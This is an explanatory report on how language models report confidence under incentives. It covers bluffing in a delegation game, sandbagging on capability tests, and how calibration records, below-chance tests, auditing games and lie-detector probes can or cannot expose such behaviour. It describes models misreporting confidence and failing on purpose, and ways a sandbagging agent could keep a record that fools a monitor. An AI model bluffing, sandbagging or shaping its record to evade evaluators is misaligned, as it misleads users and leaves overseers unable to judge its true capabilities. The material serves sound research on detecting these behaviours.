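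The reason is that a contestant who is far ahead can accept a worse average score in exchange for a steadier one. With 32 events, an honest contestant that reports 90% loses if ten or more of the likely outcomes fail to occur, whereas one that reports 70% loses only if 13 or more fail. The gain is tiny, because the honest contestant already loses only about one contest in 1,200, compared with one in 180,000 for the cautious one. Neither a person nor a training process would easily detect the difference. If a contestant did respond to it, events given 70% would occur 90% of the time, so the record would show underconfidence and users could recalibrate.

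Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants of similar skill will report roughly what they believe if each is unsure enough of what the other will report. They expect contestants to exaggerate again when several are strong, because each must then beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the best forecaster will still usually win if there are enough events. A contest might therefore be a good way to choose a forecaster even if it doesn't produce honest forecasts.

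Contests also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realising that sharing wasn't in their interest, especially in tournaments with prize money.

The scoring method itself can cause misreporting even without a prize. Some platforms averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time that a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise won't happen, in which case the question stays open for a year. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole record. If it doesn't, they make up only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

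$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

This is lowest at $p = 74\%$, even though the forecaster believes 10%.

### Betting everything on one guess

Benchmarks for language models work like contests, because developers and users pay most attention to the top model. Paleka and colleagues warn that many questions on a benchmark may depend on the same event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, for example, forecasts about American politics in 2025 depended heavily on who would win. An honest model would average over both results, but if a model assumed one result and guessed right, it would score extremely well.

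Suppose 100 questions depend on an election between two candidates. Half have a 90% chance of a yes if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does, and the other half have the reverse. A model that thinks the candidates are equally likely to win should report 50% on every question, for a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead reports as if one candidate were certain to win, it gives 90% or 10% on each question. Its expected score is then 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if the other does, for an average of 0.41. Misreporting therefore worsens the model's expected score, but half the time it easily beats an honest model.

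When the bet succeeds, the calibration record also looks excellent. Events that the model gave a 90% chance occur about 90% of the time, and its resolution is about 0.16, compared with zero for the honest model. Most of this apparent skill comes from one lucky guess, so the 100 outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem. If many models make different bets, the top scorer will probably be an overconfident model that guessed right.

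Developers who keep whichever model scores best may select for this behaviour without anyone intending it. A human winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described doing it on purpose, choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models behave this way, partly because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

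They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that no single event affects all the results. A model that bets on a toss-up in each of four periods would then have to guess right all four times, which happens one time in 16.

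## How do language models report confidence when it pays to distort it?

Zhou and colleagues could measure their agents' exaggeration because each agent had reported its confidence before any payoffs were mentioned. Without that earlier report, exaggeration would be hard to separate from ordinary error, because language models misjudge their own chances even when there is no payoff for doing so.

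### Confidence with nothing at stake

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher estimates for tasks they went on to solve than for tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

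In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning \$1 for each task they solved and losing \$1 for each failure. A model had an even chance of being able to solve each task. After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which is the ideal rate, but its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. Alternatively, the stated number may be a poor guide to the estimate that drives the model's decisions. Either way, a monitor can learn from decisions as well as reports. An agent that claims an 80% chance of success but turns down an even-money bet on it is either very cautious or doesn't hold the belief it reports.

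Training can improve self-assessment. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't produce reliable choices. Reinforcement learning worked much better, without reducing the model's ability to solve problems. It rewarded a model when its choice matched its results over five earlier attempts. After this training, one 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly on 87.8% of mathematics questions.

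A version of the same model trained to imitate written explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, so it would have done better by attempting every question. It had learned roughly how many questions it could solve, but not which ones.

On some tasks, models have little self-knowledge to report. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a judgement task about an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. A monitor couldn't detect a strategic loss of information on such a task, because honest confidence reports contain almost none.

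### A game of delegation

Arghal and colleagues study what happens when a confident report earns an AI agent money. In their Confidence Game, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent knows whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It reports one of these two numbers, and the user decides whether to delegate. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, delegating is worth $p - 0.10$ to her and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she wants to delegate only if $p$ is above 60%.

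The game lasts two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. She also doesn't know whether it is able, meaning that 80% of tasks are easy for it, or less able, meaning that only 20% are. She learns about both from its reports and results, but sees a result only if she delegates. A strategic agent's only goal is to earn fees.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected all agents to report honestly, she would expect 15% of 85% reports to fail, whether or not the agent was strategic. She couldn't learn anything about the agent from a failure, so a strategic agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

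If the user suspects bluffing, a failure does count against the agent. An agent with a reputation strong enough to survive one failure should still always bluff. If one failure would end the relationship, the agent has to weigh the two fees. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on today's fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one. Bluffing on a hard task earns today's fee for certain and loses the next one with probability 85%, so it pays if

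$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta > 0.46$$

A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It doesn't stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck. Understating confidence on an easy task can also occur in equilibrium, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

### What the model reported

Arghal and colleagues tested one model as the agent, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. For each of 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight $\delta$, they gave the model an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was 15%. It almost never understated its chance on the easy tasks, reporting 85% on 98% of them.

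The prompt gave the true chance, so these errors can't come from poor self-knowledge. But the prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how often this model misleads a user when it is told to pursue the fee and allowed to misreport, not how often a model would do so unprompted.

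The model bluffed less than a perfectly calculating agent would. With $\delta$ at 0.65, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in situations where the theory predicts a bluff on every one. It seems to have bluffed less because it underestimated how readily the user would accept a high report. The model also had to state the payoff it expected from each report, and these payoffs implied that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time in situations where she was certain to accept. Where its reputation was completely safe, it expected to earn less than half of the next fee. When its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the one with the higher payoff 95% of the time, so a model with a more accurate picture of the user would presumably bluff more.

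The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Across five versions, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, with the lowest rate in the version that asked for the payoffs. Comparing results within one version is therefore safer. When $\delta$ rose from 0.45 or less to 0.65, bluffing rose by 12 to 16 percentage points in the situations where the user was willing to trust the agent. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the payoff itself must have influenced the reports.

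### What no user can recover

A user who knows that the agent bluffs can discount its reports. How much this helps depends on how many of the agent's tasks are hard. Using the measured rates for a single round, the table gives the user's total gain over 100 tasks, compared with doing all of them herself:

| Agent | Honest reports | Bluffing, trusting user | Bluffing, user who knows the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
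| Able (80 easy tasks) | 20.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Less able (20 easy tasks) | 5.0 | −15.2 | 0 |

Each easy task she delegates gains her 0.25 on average, and each hard one loses her 0.45. With the able agent, tasks reported at 85% succeed about 76% of the time. This is still above 60%, so knowing about the bluffs doesn't change her decision to delegate, and she can't tell which tasks to do herself. With the less able agent, only 36% of such tasks succeed. If she knows this, she stops delegating, which avoids the loss of 15.2 but also gives up the gain of 5.0 that honest reports would have brought.

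Arghal and colleagues make the same calculation over two rounds and all 100 situations, with a mixture of honest and strategic agents. A trusting user loses 68% of the benefit that honest agents would have brought. About 71% of that loss, or 48 of the 68 points, remains even for a user who knows the bluffing rates and how common each type of agent is. This is because easy and hard tasks receive the same reports, so a sceptical user still can't tell them apart.

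The exact figures depend on the prompt and on an untested assumption. The experiment measured only the first round, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second, where two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. With other versions of the prompt, the calculated total loss is as high as 85%.

### Real mathematics questions

In practice, nobody tells a model its true chance of success. Arghal and colleagues therefore also gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions. They asked each question both outside the game and as its first round. The model answered and could state any confidence from 0 to 100%. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

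| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers and only about a third from higher stated confidence. The cause of the worse answers is unknown. The drop in accuracy persisted with a shorter game prompt, with longer responses allowed, and with the instruction to reason removed. The agent seems unlikely to have underperformed deliberately, since failing would only damage its reputation.

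The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also halved. Arghal and colleagues treat this as independent of the drop in accuracy, which seems too strong. If a model starts missing questions it usually gets right, it will be highly confident in more of its wrong answers, and that alone would shrink the difference. But the confidence reports also became cruder. In the game, 94% of them were multiples of 10 percentage points, compared with 10% when the model answered plainly. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 100%, so a user couldn't tell which of those answers were more likely to be right.

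### Would a monitor have noticed?

A monitor with access to the mathematics record would have seen both calibration and discrimination worsen. In the simpler game, an able agent's reports of 85% would come true 76% of the time, and by the earlier sample-size rule, about 130 outcomes would be enough to detect that gap. So misreporting is visible in cases like these, where the agent made no attempt to keep its record calibrated.

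Recognising the motive is harder. A monitor who saw only the answers from the game would find the model overconfident by 19 percentage points. This gap isn't evidence of strategy, because every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident without any incentive. About half of the gap was already there when the model was asked plainly, but the monitor would need those baseline reports to know this.

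The other half isn't necessarily strategic, because the two prompts differed in more than the payoff. The game prompt was much longer, and there is good evidence that this kind of difference can shift confidence by itself:

- *Reasoning Shift* (2026) showed models identical pieces of reasoning and found that they stated lower confidence, on average, under a plain prompt than when the prompt contained additional context.
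- *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in a prompt raise stated confidence and weaken its link to the probabilities inside the model.
- Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, changed only whether the prompt praised caution or competence. Praise for caution led a small open-weight model to hedge more and make fewer confident errors.

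Stated confidence on the mathematics questions rose by only 3.5 points, which is small enough that the change of prompt could explain some or all of it. Of the answers the model had rated below 60% in its plain reports, 65% were rated 60% or higher in the game. Some would have moved up anyway, because a model's confidence varies from one request to the next, but Arghal and colleagues didn't compare repeated plain reports, so it is unclear how many.

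Zhou and colleagues' neutral condition avoids this problem because it also asked the agents for a second report. A monitor could go further by keeping the whole game prompt and changing only the payment. One version could pay the agent the same fee whatever it reports, and another could pay it more for a low report. If the agent's reported confidence rises when high reports pay more and falls when low reports pay more, the length and tone of the prompt can't be responsible.

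Baseline reports also have to come from the same stage of the work as the reports they are compared with. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks, so a baseline from before the first step would make an honest report from the last step look inflated. A system that has learned what the baseline is for could also distort it, as with the forecasts sent to an unread archive.

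### Penalties that left confidence unchanged

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. The researchers told ten models that they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. The models' stated confidence barely changed as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 100.

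Points here depended on the answer, not on the stated confidence, which nobody used to decide anything. An agent that cared only about points therefore had no reason to change its confidence. An honest agent shouldn't have changed it either, because a larger penalty doesn't make a wrong answer more likely. Wang and colleagues call the stable confidence desirable. Their result is good evidence that models don't adjust their confidence whenever a prompt mentions higher stakes, but it can't show whether they would misreport it for a reward.

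What should have changed was how often the models answered. A model with confidence $c$ expects $c - \lambda(1-c)$ points from answering, so it should abstain unless

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10, the confidence threshold for answering is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%. The models almost never abstained. On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% when penalties were 10 or more, yet its decisions were consistent with the threshold only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

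This is a puzzle if the models in the other experiments were calculating their payoffs. Part of the answer may be that abstaining required them to work out a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models abstain more when their confidence is low, and that they respond to a threshold if the prompt states it. In one model, Kumaran and colleagues also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less and lowering it made the model abstain more, so confidence was affecting the decision. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, where a failure lost only as much as a success earned, the models' decisions also fitted their stated chances fairly well. Wang and colleagues' models likewise followed the rule much more closely when penalties were small.

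Models' tendencies to answer and to sound confident could explain the rest. The Confidence Game and Zhou and colleagues' experiment both reward higher confidence, which reinforces the second tendency, whereas a large penalty works against the first. If this is right, these two experiments overstate how readily models respond to incentives in general. Rewarding a model for understating its chances of success would be a good test. Such misreports matter because people who reject a project over a low estimate may never learn whether it would have succeeded.

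There is some evidence that models respond to payoffs even without such a habit. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had models report their preferences under different rules for allocating places. The models were almost perfectly truthful under a rule that makes honesty the best strategy, but they misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, which can reward people for misstating their first choice. This fits the contrast between the Confidence Game, where the report earned a fee, and the penalty study, where it did not.

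### Exaggerating without pooling

None of these experiments gave a model both a reason to mislead and a reason to stay calibrated. The closest is *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of vague advice in which a model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, but the model earns most if the action is higher than the number by a fixed amount $b$.

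Economic theory predicts that the sender and receiver can communicate only in intervals, a form of pooling in which many different numbers share one message. If $b = 0.12$, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender that sees exactly 0.26 would like an action $b$ higher, at 0.38. This is equally far from both responses, so the sender gains nothing by lying about the interval. Senders on either side of the boundary prefer the honest message.

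Across eight models, the usual response was to state the true number plus $b$. At $b = 0.01$, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Because each true number produces a different report, a receiver with a record of past reports can subtract $b$, and the exaggeration gains the model nothing. Several models could also name a correct interval when the prompt gave the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in at least 84% of its messages, three other reasoning models did so less often, and the four models without extended reasoning never did.

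No model adopted the intervals without this hint, but none would have gained by doing so. When the receiver learns from past messages, vagueness only makes the receiver's action less accurate, which hurts the sender too. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their study can't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

The Confidence Game could provide such a test with a change to its rules. At present the agent can report only 15% or 85%, so every bluff damages its calibration. Under the new rules, it could report any number, and the user would stop trusting it if its record failed a calibration test. An able agent succeeds on 71% of its tasks overall, so it could report 71% every time and be perfectly calibrated. Since 71% is above the user's threshold of 60%, she would delegate everything and the agent would collect every fee. Over 100 tasks she would gain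 11.0, which is less than the 14.6 she gains under the bluffing that Arghal and colleagues measured, and less than the 20.0 she would gain from honest reports.

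## Can a calibration record reveal hidden capability?

In the Confidence Game, an agent might lie about its chance of success, but it had no reason to fail on purpose, unlike an agent that wants to seem less able than it is. AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that sandbags on these tests could go into use with too few safeguards. A model could sandbag without scheming. A developer might cause it by accident, through a shallow attempt to make the model forget dangerous knowledge, or might maliciously train the model to fail.

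A monitor could ask the model to predict its own results and then check whether the predictions are calibrated. But in this case the model controls the results as well as the predictions.

### Forty hidden tasks

Suppose an agent can solve 90 of 100 tasks but solves only 50. It could report a 50% chance of success on every task. Half of the tasks then succeed, so the agent is perfectly calibrated, with no resolution. Or it could choose in advance which 50 tasks to solve, report 100% on those and 0% on the others. It is again perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is now as high as it can be. The table compares these records with those of two honest agents that can also solve 90 tasks:

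| Agent | Tasks solved | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reports 90% on every task | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Honest, knows which tasks it will solve | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sandbagging, reports 50% on every task | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sandbagging, reports 100% or 0% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both sandbagging agents hide their ability to do 40 tasks. The one in the last row has a higher resolution than an honest agent with perfect self-knowledge, because the upper limit on resolution is higher when an agent succeeds at half its tasks than when it succeeds at 90%. A monitor who took high resolution as a sign of openness would therefore trust this sandbagging agent more than the honest one.

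The record sets a lower limit on what the agent can do, because the agent is able to do the tasks it solved, barring luck or cheating. But a failure doesn't show that the agent was unable to succeed, even if the agent correctly predicted it. The record is therefore much more useful to a customer who wants to know that an agent can do a job than to a safety evaluator who wants to know that it can't.

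Rewording the question as "What is your chance of success if you try your hardest?" doesn't solve the problem. If the agent says 10%, the monitor can check that answer only against the agent's own attempts, and the agent decides how hard to try.

### Forecasts that change the event

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences the event it predicts. For example, a public warning that a bank may fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, making the failure more likely. Predicting one's own performance is an extreme case of a performative forecast.

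Let $f(p)$ be the chance of the event once the forecaster has reported $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$E(p) = (p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

This is the formula from the proof that honesty minimises the Brier score, with $f(p)$ in place of the fixed belief $b$. The report can now change the second term, which was fixed in that proof, so the forecaster also gains by making the event more predictable.

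Suppose each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to a bank's chance of failure. A report is self-confirming, or a *fixed point*, if it equals the chance of failure that results from it. The table gives this report for two banks, along with the report that has the best expected score:

| Chance of failure after a forecast of 0% | Self-confirming report | Its expected score | Best-scoring report | Its expected score | Resulting chance of failure |
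|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 0.1875 | 100% | 0.10 | 90% |

For the weaker bank, the forecaster gets its best Brier score by announcing that failure is certain, which raises the chance of failure to 90%. The score rewards it both for misstating its belief and for causing the bank to fail. After enough such forecasts, a calibration record would reveal the misstatement, since only 90% of the banks fail, but it would not show that the forecasts caused most of the failures.

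Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best-scoring report is generally not a fixed point when forecasts influence events. For yes-or-no events where that influence is limited, they showed how to design a score whose best report is as close to a fixed point as desired, but they proved that this is impossible for forecasts with more than two outcomes.

Even a forecaster that reports only fixed points may be able to choose what happens. Suppose people back a fundraising campaign only if they expect it to succeed, so it has a 90% chance of success after any forecast above 50% and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are both accurate, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The forecaster could therefore give 90% to its developer's campaigns and 10% to competitors' campaigns without hurting its record. With equal numbers of each, its resolution would be 0.16,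 and it would appear very good at predicting which campaigns succeed.

An agent that predicts its own performance has even more freedom, because it can make almost any prediction of failure come true by failing on purpose. Rewarding it for accurate predictions can then encourage sandbagging. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task. If it reports 60% and tries, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it reports 0% and fails on purpose, the penalty is zero. Trying adds 0.6 times the value of a solution to its expected reward, so the agent does better by failing on purpose if a solution is worth less than 0.4 on the same scale.

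A developer can avoid creating this incentive by fixing the outcomes before training starts. Yang and colleagues did roughly this when they trained a model to assess itself, comparing each of its choices with its results on earlier attempts.

### When self-predictions still help

A sandbagging agent produces a perfect record only if its predictions match its performance. A monitor can make matching them harder by asking one copy of the agent for predictions, without mentioning a test, and giving the test to another copy. If the first copy predicts a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and the second solves only 50, the record has a gap of 40 percentage points.

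Ordinary overconfidence produces the same kind of gap, so the monitor has to measure how overconfident the agent is on tasks it has no reason to fail deliberately. If the agent overestimates itself by 10 points on ordinary chemistry and by 40 on hazardous chemistry, it may be failing the hazardous tasks on purpose, or those tasks may simply be harder in ways it doesn't recognise.

Predictions that are too good can also be suspicious. An agent that fails on purpose knows which tasks it will fail. If an agent predicts its successes poorly in everyday work but predicts every failure on one test, a monitor should look more closely. This clue is missing when the agent reports 50% on everything. Barkan and colleagues think models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits some risks from misaligned AI for now, but they warn that this knowledge could improve quickly.

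Comparing tests with ordinary work can also help, because an agent may have to show its ability at work to be useful. If an agent solves 50% of the tasks on a test and 90% of similar tasks for customers, a monitor needs only about 17 tasks in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Self-predictions can also help. An agent that predicts a 20% success rate on a test, but regularly accepts and completes the same kind of job elsewhere, has misreported in at least one sense, even if it then scores 20%.

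Ordinary work rarely calls for the most dangerous abilities, so there may be nothing to compare test results with. An agent may also behave the same way in tests and ordinary work if it suspects someone is comparing them. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can already recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. For these reasons, most researchers studying sandbagging look for evidence outside the calibration record.

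### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who feign memory loss or other impairments, for example to win compensation. One of their methods is to ask multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 35 or fewer right is less than 1 in 500, so a person who does this probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. The method works because reliably wrong answers contain information, which is also why a forecaster who swaps 20% and 80% keeps its resolution.

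Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small open-weight models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The graduate-level questions had ten options each, so guessing would get 10% right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, once under normal instructions and once after being told to deliberately perform like a much weaker model.

The instruction to underperform did not push the score significantly below 10% in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction, so their results provide little evidence about the method. Llama followed it, and its economics score, for example, fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. A monitor who saw only the lower score would have mistaken Llama for a weaker model performing at its full ability.

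The result changed when Cacioli told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen and Phi then scored below chance in most subjects, and Qwen scored only 2.4% in economics. Each model answered only about 167 questions per subject under this instruction, so some low scores, such as Phi's 8.4% in law, are compatible with guessing. But the lowest scores show that these models can find right answers and avoid them, even though they didn't interpret "underperform" as a request to do so.

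The method raised no false alarms when the models answered normally or when the prompt warned them of a high-stakes test. A score far below chance is therefore strong evidence that a model has information about the right answers, although it may have misread the instructions rather than set out to deceive. A score above chance is very weak evidence of honesty. The agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks would score exactly at chance on two-option questions and far above chance on ten-option questions. Scores below chance are rare even among people who feign impairment, so clinicians combine several tests.

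Llama's answers did show another sign of sandbagging. When told to underperform, it chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, compared with about 20% if its choices were spread evenly. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, moved the answers to new positions to check whether the content of those options explained this, but Llama's preference for certain positions hardly changed. When the right answer was fifth, it scored 72.1%, far above the 38.0% it scored overall when answering normally.

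A monitor could look for such clustering without the right answers or access to the model's internals. However, only one small model showed it, in response to one very explicit instruction. Nobody knows how often other prompts would produce the same pattern in an honest model, and Cacioli expects the signal may weaken as models become more sophisticated.

### What the auditing games found

Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave evaluators a harder and more realistic problem. They used an *auditing game* between two teams. The red team trained five models from Llama-3.3-70B. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but could have odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

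The password gave the researchers proof of what the model could do, which a monitor normally lacks. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The password couldn't contain any help with the questions, so the extra points had to come from ability the model already had.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three benign ones of sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct examples from each test. It classified two of the five correctly.

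Calling every model benign would have got three right. Chance could easily explain the blue team's result, though, because someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate. In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models, mostly by reading answers and changing prompts. The main game does show that experienced researchers, with far more access than a calibration record provides, can miss sandbagging and can also see it where there is none.

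Training the sandbagging models gave the most useful result. A single correct demonstration from a test restored their full performance on that test. This didn't work when the demonstration came from a different test on which the model wasn't sandbagging.

But the same training sometimes improved benign models too. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 90% after one demonstration. One example can hardly have taught it to solve 40 more tasks out of 100, so it probably had most of the ability already. It may have tried its best before the demonstration and failed because it misunderstood the format or how much effort was expected. Training can therefore reveal hidden ability without showing whether the model hid it deliberately. The ability may matter more to a safety evaluator than the motive. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before relying on a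 test.

This remedy may restore password-locked models more easily than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal, which might resist the training. It also requires a correct demonstration, which may be impossible to supply if the task is beyond both people and every trusted model. Real cases of sandbagging could be easier to find than the red team's, though. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, while a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning.

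### Can a detector read the belief?

A reliable lie detector would show what a model believes, which a calibration record does not. If a model says it can't solve a task, the monitor could check whether the model believes this without having it try.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors. One was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning and answer. Two were *probes*, which are small classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The fourth asked the tested model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

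They first tested the detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. Some, for example, underperformed on mathematics questions only in English.

The results use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. A detector that guesses scores 0.5.

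| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe, used after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. It scored that high partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The detector would presumably do worse on a model whose reasoning didn't mention what it was hiding.

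Even a detector that seems accurate can raise more false alarms than correct ones when lies are rare. Earlier researchers had reported that the existing probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest statements. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. If a monitor applied the corrected probe to 10,000 statements, of which 100 were lies, it would catch about 73 lies and wrongly flag about 99 honest statements, so more than half of the alarms would be false. If only 10 statements were lies, there would be about 7 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

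The right threshold also varies between settings. Cooney and colleagues set three of the detectors to flag 1% of ordinary text. On the trained models, the existing probe still scored a lie higher than an honest statement about 75% of the time, but at this threshold it did little better than guessing. To choose a better threshold, a monitor would need correctly labelled examples of the same model's lies and honest statements, but the detector was supposed to provide those labels.

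Testing a detector raises the same difficulty. A model that makes a false statement isn't lying if training has changed its belief, or if it has only learned to repeat the words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Researchers can be sure that a test model is lying only if they already have some way to detect the lie, so the tests leave out the lies that would be hardest to find.

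Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help alongside other evidence. For example, a monitor could use a weak detector to decide which test results to investigate through further training. The detector's result alone wouldn't justify concluding that a model is sandbagging or that it is honest.

### How far evaluators trust the evidence

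Developers already have to make decisions with this imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that Anthropic may be underestimating these capabilities, and another is that it may be underestimating how often the models recognise evaluations.

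METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training are good enough. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

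So it matters whether the models' capabilities really are limited. If the only evidence were tests that a model could fail on purpose, the argument would be close to circular, because evaluators would be using the model's apparent weakness to dismiss the danger that it was hiding its strength. The evidence is probably better than that, because developers train their models hard on many useful skills and watch them do large amounts of real work, and the auditing games suggest that direct training makes an ability difficult to hide. The argument is weakest for abilities that developers neither train nor see in use, such as sabotaging a project undetected.

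The review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call relatively lightweight, also relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its tests rather than testing the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

More access would help only if evaluators knew what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

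Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has since begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The October reviewers did not have this access. If it extends to records of the models' everyday work and to copies that evaluators can train, the team could run two checks that don't depend on a model's predictions about itself. It could compare the model's test results with its performance elsewhere, and it could measure how much training on a few demonstrations improves the model's scores.
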